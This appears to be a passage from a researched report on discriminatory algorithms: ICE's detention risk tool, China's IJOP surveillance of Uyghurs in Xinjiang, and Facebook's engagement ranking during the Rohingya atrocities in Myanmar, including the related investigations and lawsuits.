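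ICE's defence is the best evidence for this criticism. Almost three years after removing release from the tool's possible results, the agency tried to show that its decisions were individual by telling Hellerstein that a supervisor made them after using a computerised risk assessment. This resembles masking discrimination behind a model, but the evidence that ICE intended to deceive is mixed, because it didn't announce the change but confirmed it when reporters asked. Hausman's data lacked race and nationality, so he could not tell whether the change harmed some groups of immigrants more than others.

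### Whether the tool still matters

The dispute in New York continued after the settlement. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the office released one person and offered bond to nobody, a detention rate of 99.8%. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) takes these figures from a motion that the plaintiffs' lawyers filed in March 2025. Joe Biden was president for nearly all of that period, so the problem continued after the administration that removed the release recommendation had left office. Hellerstein has since ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. According to Newsday, he wrote that the statistics showed no real change in the office's practices. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* says that ICE must remain under monitoring until it complies.

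The program's risk scores probably matter less now than they did in 2017. In 2025, the second Trump administration began treating many more immigrants as subject to mandatory detention, including people ICE could previously have released. Under the rules that Evans and Koulish published, the program recommended detention for anyone subject to mandatory detention, whatever their scores. If ICE applies the same rule to the larger group, the program will recommend detaining even those with low scores.

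By November 2025, well over 100 federal district judges had rejected the administration's reading of the law, though higher courts could still overrule them. The program's advice could regain some influence where ICE has to make individual decisions again. Hausman's New York records end in 2019, so they don't show what the program recommends today. ICE still used risk ratings in some form in August 2025, when it cited a man's "risk classification" as its reason for moving him from a federal jail in Brooklyn to a county jail.

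## Xinjiang: a surveillance system aimed at a people

Xinjiang is a region in western China with about 26 million people, roughly 45% of them Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people with their own Turkic language. In late 2016, the Chinese government began a campaign of mass detention without trial against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Credible estimates put the number of people in camps at up to a million. To help choose whom to detain, officials used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that gathers data on everyone in the region and flags people for officers to investigate. The government says it was fighting terrorism. Leaked records suggest that officials held most detainees for peaceful, everyday behaviour such as studying the Quran, travelling or receiving calls from abroad.

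### What the police app asked officers to find out

In early 2018, the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use to communicate with the IJOP. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, took the app apart and reconstructed many of its screens. The group's 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes the results. The researchers had no password, so they saw forms, menus and code but no records of real people. They also could not examine the central system.

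The app has fields for a person's height, blood type, car, bank account, relatives, religion and politics. The central system adds data from security cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters and petrol stations, and from devices that detect nearby phones and computers. One menu lists 36 types of people for special attention. Another lists 51 internet tools deemed suspicious, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round censorship. Officials also considered it suspicious if someone donated to a mosque, avoided their neighbours or seldom used the front door.

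The table gives some of the alerts that the IJOP sent to officers.

| Reason for the alert | What the officer had to find out |
|---|---|
| A household used an unusual amount of electricity | Whether there was an innocent reason, such as new appliances or building work |
| Someone bought petrol for a car registered to another person | Why the driver was not the owner |
| The system lost track of a phone, identity card or car | Where it was and why it had disappeared |
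| Someone stayed abroad "too long" | Why they went and whom they knew there |
| Someone's relative opened a new phone account | Why the relative needed it |

The officer questioned the person or their family, sometimes searched a phone, and recorded in the app whether the police should investigate further. Officials then weighed the results along with other information and sent some people to "political education" camps. The process could be much faster at checkpoints, where machines recognised people by their faces, identity cards or phones. Officers could then receive instructions from the IJOP to collect information, hold someone for questioning or arrest them immediately.

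Many of these alerts concerned behaviour that is legal in China. No Chinese law limits how long people may stay abroad or makes it a crime to use WhatsApp. A woman living abroad, whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin, said police rang her mother and accused the mother of lying about how long she had had her phone number. Frightened, the mother used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card and called Aylin. Police detained both mother and son.

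Most of the behaviour on the app's lists has nothing to do with religion or ethnicity, and the IJOP collected data on Han Chinese, the country's majority, as well as on Muslims. But officials also gave people risk scores that started at 100 points, and in some places they deducted points from people simply for being Uyghur, according to *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation. Because this rule names the group, it is direct evidence of intent, like the age limits that iTutorGroup allegedly used.

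### The people on the Aksu list

The app's menus don't show which investigations ended in detention, but a leaked spreadsheet called "List of IJOP Trainees" provides better evidence. It names more than 2,000 people from Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang, and gives the date of each detention, between mid-2016 and late 2018, and the reason, usually in a sentence or two. Human Rights Watch's *Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses the spreadsheet.

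An anonymous source in Xinjiang had sent the file to Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 close relatives in it, and two experts on the region judged it authentic. Human Rights Watch found no verdicts in the public court database for 20 people whose past crimes the file listed, but that database is far from complete. The file is probably genuine, though it covers only one part of one prefecture.

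Officials detained people for wearing a veil, having too many children, using Skype, repeatedly switching off a phone or being young. They detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and later letting his wife wear a veil. They detained a woman for going to the city of Kashgar once and spending one night in Hotan, both in 2013.

The spreadsheet lists terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of the detentions. About a fifth of these people had supposedly downloaded or shared extremist material. The rest were relatives of someone who had done so or of someone detained for terrorism or extremism. The spreadsheet contains no accusation that any of them committed, planned or supported violence. Officials are unlikely to have had evidence tying hundreds of people to a plot and recorded none of it, though such brief entries could leave out secret intelligence.

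The IJOP flagged a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Her entry records their length to the second. Human Rights Watch called the number, and Ms. T's sister answered. She said that police had interrogated Ms. T around the date of her detention and had asked about the sister herself, because she lived abroad. The sisters have had no direct contact since. The sister later heard through someone else that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends. She believes the work is forced, because Ms. T had been training for a different career.

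Officials could treat a flag as sufficient grounds for detention. Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist, told Kang that the IJOP had flagged her in February 2018 for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss thought it was a mistake until he saw her name in the system. Police then took her to a camp and said they didn't need to explain anything because she was on the list.

### Why ordinary accuracy is the wrong test

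The IJOP correctly identified Ms. T as having received calls from abroad. An audit of how reliably it detected such calls might have found almost no errors. The harm came from what officials did with correct information, and a more accurate system would have identified more people like her for them to detain.

Ms. T was a false positive if the system was meant to find terrorists, but not if it was meant to find people with foreign ties. The Aksu list fits the second purpose better, as does what happened in the camps, where officials held people until they could establish or instil loyalty to the state. In practice, the objective was to find people whose religion, family or way of life made officials doubt that loyalty. Detaining people for those reasons is persecution, even if some officials sincerely believed they were preventing terrorism.

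Even a highly accurate system for finding terrorists would have flagged mostly innocent people. Suppose that 1,300 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims were planning an attack, and that a system caught 99% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. (All these figures except the 13 million are invented.) It would flag 1,287 attackers and about 130,000 other people, so about 99 out of every 100 people it flagged would be innocent. Police who wanted to detain only the attackers would have to investigate each case carefully first.

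Equalising the results between ethnic groups would not have helped either. Officials could have done that by sending hundreds of thousands of Han Chinese to camps for using WhatsApp, which would have made the campaign less discriminatory but more harmful. Unequal error rates matter in the British face searches because the police have a legitimate reason to look for a burglar, whereas searching for people because they pray is unfair however the errors are distributed.

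The system in Xinjiang also made ordinary errors. A former police officer found that cameras often misidentified people, and engineers once hurried to fix a software bug so that hundreds of people wrongly rated high-risk could go free. Fixing such errors helps people who were wrongly flagged, but not those the system correctly identified as having studied the Quran.

### How much was artificial intelligence

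Much of the IJOP seems to consist of simple rules. If the driver is not the car's registered owner, for example, an officer must investigate. A similar rule about foreign calls would have been enough to flag Ms. T. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system also used more advanced methods. Popular accounts often describe the IJOP as an artificial intelligence that predicts crimes. Its builder, the state-owned military contractor China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), encouraged this view in 2016 by announcing that it would use data on people's everyday behaviour to predict terrorism.

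The Associated Press had more direct evidence about the central software, in the form of internal emails and a database from the Chinese surveillance company Landasoft, which the freelance journalist Yael Grauer had obtained. According to The Independent, reporters searched for the phone numbers in the material and compared it with public information. Kang says Landasoft's software powered the IJOP and was a copy of i2, a program from the American company IBM that helps police find connections in data. Human Rights Watch names CETC as the builder, so the two companies may have supplied different parts.

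Landasoft's software combined police data into a file on each person and added tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people, worked out their risk scores and decided whom to detain. They deducted points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur. If each of these took off ten points (an invented figure), a bearded 30-year-old Uyghur would start with 70 points out of 100 before anyone looked at what he had done. Like the points in the US immigration detention tool, such a score can be calculated without machine learning. The face-recognition cameras did use machine learning, but most of the process that Kang and Human Rights Watch describe could work with just a large database, a list of rules and a huge number of officials.

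Since 2014, the government has sent 200,000 state employees to make regular visits to people's homes, and during the crackdown it recruited nearly 100,000 police officers. Workers connected more than 7,000 police outposts to the surveillance network. In one week in 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and officials detained most of them.

Officials also had arrest quotas, according to six former officers and administrators whom Kang interviewed and an official who spoke to Human Rights Watch in 2019. A quota sets the number of arrests in advance, so officers must lower their standard until they have enough people. The official said they began arresting people at random, including drunks, people who argued with their neighbours and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism.

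Officers often obeyed the system out of fear. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, told Kang that their superiors said "computers cannot lie". But the official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said he and his colleagues later stopped taking the alerts seriously. If the IJOP had lost track of someone, they asked him whether he had been working in his fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that all was well. They were exhausted, and some may have felt guilty. Careless review let a machine's mistakes through in most of the other cases, but here it probably kept some people out of the camps.

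China's surveillance systems may also not work together as smoothly as their suppliers promise. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents from across the country. It found that coordination between the systems was "partial at best" and that their effectiveness was uncertain. These findings cover all of China, but surveillance went further in Xinjiang than elsewhere. Even a badly coordinated system can do enormous harm if officials can detain people without having to be right about them.

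### Cameras that pick out Uyghurs

Some Chinese companies have developed software that estimates whether a face belongs to a Uyghur. It learns from photographs labelled by ethnicity and can alert police without identifying the person.

In December 2020, the surveillance industry publication IPVM and the *Washington Post* reported on a document from the telecoms company Huawei. According to the document, face recognition software from the company Megvii had passed a test on Huawei's equipment in 2018, and the functions tested included a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei replied that this was only a test and that nobody had used the function in the real world. Megvii said it did not design its systems to target or label ethnic groups. The document is good evidence that the function existed, but it does not show that police used it. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, names both companies among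 those that contributed to surveillance in Xinjiang.

Human Rights Watch at first reported that the IJOP app used Megvii's face recognition. Megvii correctly replied that nobody had ever actively used its account in the app. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the code did not work and corrected its report.

Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, said in July 2022 that it had stopped fitting them with software that could identify ethnic minorities. A report published a year later contradicted this, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). Kang found that the American computer maker Dell had also advertised such a function in 2019, when it and a Chinese surveillance firm promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" on Dell's official Chinese social media account.

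*How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the phrase "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm" also appears among search terms that researchers took from the language of Chinese surveillance. This suggests that ethnicity detection has become a standard category for officials or suppliers, but it reveals little about how well the software works.

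### The UN assessment and China's answer

The UN human rights office published its assessment on 31 August 2022 (OHCHR, 2022). It interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in facilities there. It also studied laws, court decisions, satellite pictures and leaked documents, but did not base any finding on a leaked document alone. Two thirds of the former detainees described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment.

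The UN assessment concluded that the detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity", according to CSW's *UN alleges China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* (2022). It is more cautious about surveillance. According to a passage in ASIS's *UN Investigation Finds Human Rights Violations*, face-recognition cameras, checkpoints, access to phones and big data analysis had "reportedly" driven the monitoring. The UN's evidence is therefore stronger on what happened to detainees than on how the software selected them.

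China rejected the whole document. *UN's Xinjiang report 'coercive diplomacy'* (Zhang, 2022), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that a government spokesperson called the document illegal and said it relied mainly on "a few anti-China separatists" while ignoring information from the government. The claim that it ignored government information is hard to sustain, because OHCHR cites Chinese government papers and statistics throughout. OHCHR also asked the government for specific data in March 2021 but received no formal response.

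China mainly argues that the measures countered terrorism. Riots in Ürümqi, the regional capital, did kill hundreds of people in 2009, and bombers attacked a market there in 2014. Uyghur fighters have also joined armed groups in Syria and Afghanistan. The government says it has arrested 12,995 terrorists since 2014 and that there have been no terrorist incidents in Xinjiang since 2016.

Any government would have had to respond to such attacks, and the campaign may have prevented some. But the government's count of terrorists, published in 2019, equals only 1.3% of the estimated million people in the camps, and its definition of terrorism is very broad. The reasons on the Aksu list are the best evidence against the counter-terrorism defence, because officials were writing for one another and had no need to hide evidence of violence. The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it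 does not target any particular ethnicity, and that Western countries use the same technology. Many do, but that does not justify deducting points from people for being Uyghur.

### What is known about 2025 and 2026

Outsiders know much less about how the IJOP works today, because the main leaks date from 2019 or earlier. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a study from the Washington research group C4ADS, reports that the government gradually wound down the guarded camps around 2019 and 2020 and moved towards forced labour. OHCHR also found a shift to ordinary prisons. The number of people Xinjiang's courts sentenced to death or to more than five years in prison rose from 8,136 in 2016 to 86,655 in 2017.

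Kondi describes the IJOP as still in use and says its criteria include whether someone "looks Uyghur". But the government records she analysed concern data centres, so they contain little information about how police handle its alerts now. They are better evidence of continuing surveillance in daily life. In October 2024, the Yanqi Vocational Technical School signed a contract for a "smart campus" costing about $113,000. It included 15 Hikvision face recognition devices, ten for building entrances and five for the canteen. If a student breaks a curfew, the system sends an alert with a photograph. The school belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions.

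The contract also specified Intel processors and graphics cards from Nvidia or AMD, all American companies. The graphics cards are too weak to fall under US export controls on AI chips. Stricter limits on the most powerful chips would not stop such a project, because it needs only gaming cards.

A second C4ADS study, *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), examined procurement in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The researchers searched 346,298 records for 165 surveillance terms and flagged any contract with at least two of them. They found 368 such contracts in Xinjiang, according to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026). Kondi calls police the main buyers across the four regions, but in Xinjiang police were the listed buyer in only 55 of the flagged contracts, or 15%. The study can't show how large the system is, because the government may not publish its most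 sensitive contracts.

Chinese companies now dominate the market, but some American technology remains. Kang reports that Dell and its subsidiary VMware sold software and storage to police and police data providers in Xinjiang and Tibet as late as 2022. In 2025, Chinese police still had many contracts to maintain older IBM, Dell, Oracle and Microsoft products, often through other firms. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. Nvidia says it does not work with police in China, and Dell says it follows export rules. Following them is a limited defence, because the American ban on selling police equipment to China dates from 1989 and does not cover many newer or general-purpose products.

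There is some evidence that this kind of surveillance has spread beyond Xinjiang. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built an IJOP system worth nearly $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live. How officials use it is unclear. In October 2025, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described a banned ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare travel bookings with police records to warn when certain people travelled. The user did not ask ChatGPT to build it, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used it.

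A Chinese law on "ethnic unity", in force since the summer of 2026, may give officials more to look for. It requires schools to teach mainly in Mandarin and forbids parents to instil ideas that harm ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) that the state will need AI to enforce such broad rules. Officials could also enforce them through home visits and neighbours who inform on one another, both of which they used in Xinjiang.

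## Facebook in Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, a country with a Buddhist majority. In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Before and during the campaign, the army secretly ran Facebook pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya. Facebook's software ranked posts largely by how likely people were to react to them, which can favour posts that make people angry or afraid. There is no evidence that anyone at the company built the software to harm the Rohingya. Hatred clearly spread on Facebook, but it is much harder to establish how much the ranking added to the hatred or to the violence.

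### How a feed ranks posts

Facebook has far more posts to show a user than anyone could read, so its software has to put them in order. For each post, it estimates the chance that this user will like it, comment on it or share it, based on what the user did in the past and how other people have reacted. It multiplies each chance by a weight chosen by the company, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. In its simplest form, the calculation is

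score = w₁ P(like) + w₂ P(comment) + w₃ P(share),

where P is the estimated chance of each reaction and w its weight. The real formula has many more terms, but this is the core of ranking by predicted engagement.

Suppose the software has to choose between a post with a clinic's new opening hours and a false rumour that Muslims are planning an attack. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Weight | Clinic's opening hours | False rumour |
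|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 5 | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of a share | 10 | 1% | 2% |
| Total score | | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.55 |

The rumour ranks first, although users are four times as likely to like the clinic's post. If every reaction had a weight of 1, the clinic's post would score 0.23 and the rumour 0.13. Comments count towards a post's score even when they object to it. If two thirds of the comments on the rumour say that it is false, leaving those comments out would lower its score to 0.35, and the clinic's post would rank first.

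In 2014, Facebook supported a local campaign against hate speech in Myanmar by offering stickers that people could post in reply to hateful content. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), activists noticed that Facebook's software treated the stickers as a sign of interest and showed the hateful posts to more people.

Engagement is a proxy for what people find worth seeing, much as cost was a proxy for illness in the health-care score. Anyone who writes posts can learn which ones get reactions and use fake accounts to supply the first reactions themselves, whereas patients were not trying to raise their predicted costs. If early shares from fake accounts led the software to raise its estimated probability of a share from 2% to 4%, the rumour's score would rise from 0.55 to 0.75. People who plant text online to influence chatbots exploit a similar weakness.

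Many accounts of the case blame a change that Facebook called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) reported that the change's internal points system gave a like one point, a reshare five and a substantial comment thirty. Facebook announced the change in January 2018, more than four months after the mass violence began, so it can't explain what happened before then.

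But Facebook was already ranking posts by predicted reactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 Facebook also gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. That change could have affected what people saw before August, depending on when that year it took effect.

### The army's hidden pages

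Most people in Myanmar had no internet access until mobile phones became affordable around 2014, and many then used Facebook for almost everything online. By 2018 about 20 million of the country's 50 million people used it, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

In an October 2018 investigation, summarised by Transcend, the New York Times reported that Myanmar's army had spent years using Facebook to spread propaganda and false news. As many as 700 people worked on the operation. They set up pages about pop stars, models and other harmless subjects, attracted followers, and then used the pages to distribute false stories and inflammatory pictures, often about Muslims. Other fake accounts spread the posts, shouted down critics and started arguments in the comments. A ranking formula like Facebook's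 promotes posts that draw arguments and shares, whether or not the officers understood this.

The best evidence from the period of the violence comes from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the UN set up to collect evidence for courts. IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) analyses posts from July to December 2017 on 43 pages with links to the army, some of them clandestine. Investigators found more than 10,000 hateful posts, about 54 a day, on 36 of the pages. The posts called the Rohingya animals and a threat to Buddhism. Several pages often published identical material, sometimes within minutes of each other, and the campaign continued while soldiers were burning villages, as Dawn (2024) reported.

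The army also used Facebook openly. The commander-in-chief's office had a page with about 2.9 million followers, according to *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026). In August 2018 Facebook banned the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and removed 52 pages and 18 accounts that together had almost 12 million followers. Some people probably followed more than one of them, so the number of people reached was smaller.

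### Years of warnings

Facebook had very few employees who could read what people in Myanmar were posting. According to Amnesty International, it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country in 2014, based in Dublin. Reuters journalist Steve Stecklow reported in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) that only two people at the company could review Burmese posts in early 2015. The number of users was growing by millions, and even perfect rules against hate speech would have had little effect with so few people to apply them.

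Several people warned Facebook about hate speech in Myanmar between 2013 and 2015. Stecklow reports that Aela Callan, a documentary maker, raised the problem with a senior Facebook executive in November 2013. Matt Schissler, who worked in Myanmar at the time, discussed it with Facebook staff repeatedly in 2014. That July, a false rape accusation that spread on Facebook set off riots in Mandalay, in which two people died. In 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur in Myanmar, gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters and compared the company's role with that of the radio stations that incited the Rwandan genocide.

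In September 2017, during the violence, messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack and warned Muslims of an imminent Buddhist attack. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later cited the case as an example of the company's systems detecting and stopping such messages. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter that they had found the messages themselves and reported them to Facebook, and that the messages had spread widely before the company acted. Zuckerberg apologised to the organisations.

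This looks like knowing use, because Facebook's staff had heard repeatedly that people were using the platform to stir up violence in Myanmar, and the company kept growing there without hiring enough moderators. There is less evidence that staff knew before August 2017 that the ranking itself was making the problem worse in Myanmar. Amnesty International cites internal research from 2016 in which staff concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. That research was about political groups in Germany, though it should have prompted the company to check its riskiest countries.

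### The dead and the investigations

Nobody has an exact count of the dead. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, surveyed refugees in Bangladesh and estimated that at least 6,700 Rohingya died violently in the first month. In 2018 the UN's fact-finding mission called an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Solomon reports that about 392 villages were wholly or partly destroyed.

TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a 'Determining' Role in Violence* reports remarks that the mission's members made in March 2018, before they finished their work. Their written report a few months later did not go as far as the often-quoted word "determining". It called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate, as Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018) explains. The mission also called the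 company's response slow and ineffective, and regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar. But it said that how far posts had led to violence still needed to be investigated.

Facebook paid the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) for an assessment but BSR kept editorial control, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). BSR concluded that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence. It also wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne" and questioned press reports that treated it as a confession.

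Amnesty International went much further in 2022, concluding that Facebook's algorithms and pursuit of profit had "substantially contributed" to the atrocities. It drew on interviews with refugees and on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. It said that Meta, Facebook's parent company, knew or should have known that the algorithms were spreading hatred of the Rohingya.

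On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) reports that the judges found Myanmar's forces had killed 1.2% of the Rohingya in the country with genocidal intent. Myanmar says its operations responded to attacks by Rohingya insurgents on police and army posts, and its presidential spokeswoman called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026).

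The judges treated the army's hate campaign, including its Facebook pages, as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent. They found that the campaign and a history of discriminatory laws "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence", as quoted by Solomon. But they voted fourteen to one to reject the claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide. The court hears disputes between states, so it did not rule on Facebook's conduct.

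### Did the ranking make the violence worse?

Blaming Facebook's algorithm for deaths requires showing that hatred spread on the platform, that the algorithm spread it further than it would otherwise have gone, and that this changed what soldiers and civilians did. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the last.

There is no reasonable doubt that hatred spread on Facebook. The UN's investigators examined the posts and traced the pages to the army, and Facebook removed many of the pages.

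The ranking probably spread the hatred further. The activists' observation about the stickers supports this, and so does a leaked document that Amnesty International describes. The document concerns a video of Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim speeches, that was circulating in 2020. More than 70% of the video's views came from Facebook showing it to people after they watched something else. This is direct evidence of amplification in Myanmar, but it dates from three years after the violence and concerns video recommendations rather than the main feed.

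Engagement-based ranking also amplified political hostility on Twitter. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared what the ranking algorithm showed 806 American users with what they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 46% expressed hostility to the other side, against 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. The difference in hostility is clear but moderate, and it could have been larger or smaller for Burmese posts on Facebook in 2017.

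Nobody has published a similar comparison for Myanmar. The army's pages would have reached many people even without algorithmic ranking, because they had millions of followers and a chronological feed favours anyone who posts constantly. To measure the algorithm's contribution, researchers would need to know how often Facebook showed each post and to whom, and estimate how many people would have seen it in a chronological feed. Facebook says it preserved data from Myanmar in 2018 and has given some to the UN's investigators, but the data may not be enough for this calculation.

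The evidence is weakest for the last step, from amplification to violence. Soldiers carried out most of the killing under military command and did not need Facebook to persuade them to follow orders. The army had also driven large numbers of Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and the early 1990s, long before Facebook existed. But civilians took part in some attacks, and widespread hatred made it easier for the army to act without opposition at home. *Myanmar's Rohingya People Called 'Muslim Dogs' Before Attacks, ICJ Hears* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a lawyer for The Gambia, which brought the case against Myanmar, told the court about a Facebook video from August 2017. In it, a soldier promised to "clear the villages where those animals live" and urged listeners to carry swords if they could.

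Studies from other countries show that media can increase violence. Hills blocked radio signals in parts of Rwanda, which allowed *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) to compare villages with good and bad reception of the station that incited the genocide. It attributed about 10% of the participation in the violence to the station's broadcasts. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that when anti-refugee posts increased on a far-right party's Facebook page, attacks on refugees rose more in German towns with many Facebook users. The link largely disappeared during local internet outages. These results make it plausible that Facebook contributed to violence in Myanmar, but neither study measured the effect of the order in which Facebook shows posts.

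Experiments that changed how feeds are ranked have measured people's attitudes, with mixed results. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter. After ten days, users' feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave American users either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on made people's opinions on some issues more conservative but did not significantly change their hostility towards the other party.

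A shift of two points does not explain a massacre, but these users were in a democracy with many other sources of news, and they saw the altered feeds for days or weeks, not years. Schissler (2024), who had warned Facebook ten years earlier, argues in *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* that most analyses look only at posts about the Rohingya, while other kinds of content may also help cause violence. A post that presents soldiers as the nation's protectors might do so without mentioning the victims. Counts of hate speech could therefore understate Facebook's influence.

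The campaign on Facebook probably made the atrocities easier to carry out and to defend in public, and Facebook's ranking of posts probably helped the campaign. Nobody knows whether a chronological feed would have saved lives. Facebook can still be at fault, because it had years of warnings and did not hire enough people who could read Burmese.

### What Meta admits and what it disputes

Facebook accepted BSR's main criticism. Its statement, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), said that "we weren't doing enough" and "can and should do more". Facebook was admitting that it had failed to stop abuse by others. For years Facebook described itself as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022).

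That defence is partly right, since the army wrote the posts and committed the crimes. But a company that chooses which posts people see first does more than host them. *The Architecture of Hate* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) compares the case with Rwanda, where an international court convicted the founder of the hate radio station. The comparison mainly shows how the cases differ, since nobody has found that Meta intended to destroy the Rohingya. The charge against Meta is negligence or recklessness.

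Meta also points to what it did afterwards. Facebook (2018) reported that it had 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages. It also reported that in the third quarter of 2018 it found 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before anyone reported it, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. The improvement was large, but the earlier figure means that the company relied on users to report most of the hate speech it acted on while the Rohingya were fleeing. Neither percentage measures how much hate speech it missed.

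Later tests suggest that Facebook still misses a lot of hate speech. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements containing real examples of anti-Rohingya hate speech, and Facebook approved all of them. The group withdrew them before publication. Global Witness' *New investigation shows Facebook approves ads containing hate speech inciting genocide* (2022) includes Facebook's reply, in which the company said it had invested in Burmese-language technology and built a team of Burmese speakers.

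Human Rights Myanmar has since tracked more than 600 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok, a year after Facebook announced it would reduce some of its moderation. Facebook deleted about half of the posts on its own platform, a larger share than in 2017, but most of the rest stayed online even after the group reported them. Online hatred has also spread to other countries where Rohingya refugees live, and New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) describes a surge of it in Southeast Asia.

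### Lawsuits and claims for reparations

In late 2021, Rohingya refugees sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in the United States for $150 billion. Two anonymous women argued that Facebook's design had encouraged the content that incited attacks on them and their villages. On 28 April 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their case in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). The court relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users write. The judges held that this protection also covers recommending users' posts.

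The judges were uneasy about the result. Judge Marsha Berzon agreed that earlier decisions required it, but criticised her court for stretching the idea of publishing to cover conduct that has little to do with publishing. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026, *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*) see the judges' separate opinions as a sign of growing pressure to narrow the law. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

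Because the court dismissed the case before trial, it never examined whether the algorithm had contributed to the attacks. The plaintiffs might have found this hard to prove. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* dates the attacks at issue to the early 2010s, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online. A case about the 2017 attacks would have a stronger factual basis but would face the same immunity in American courts.

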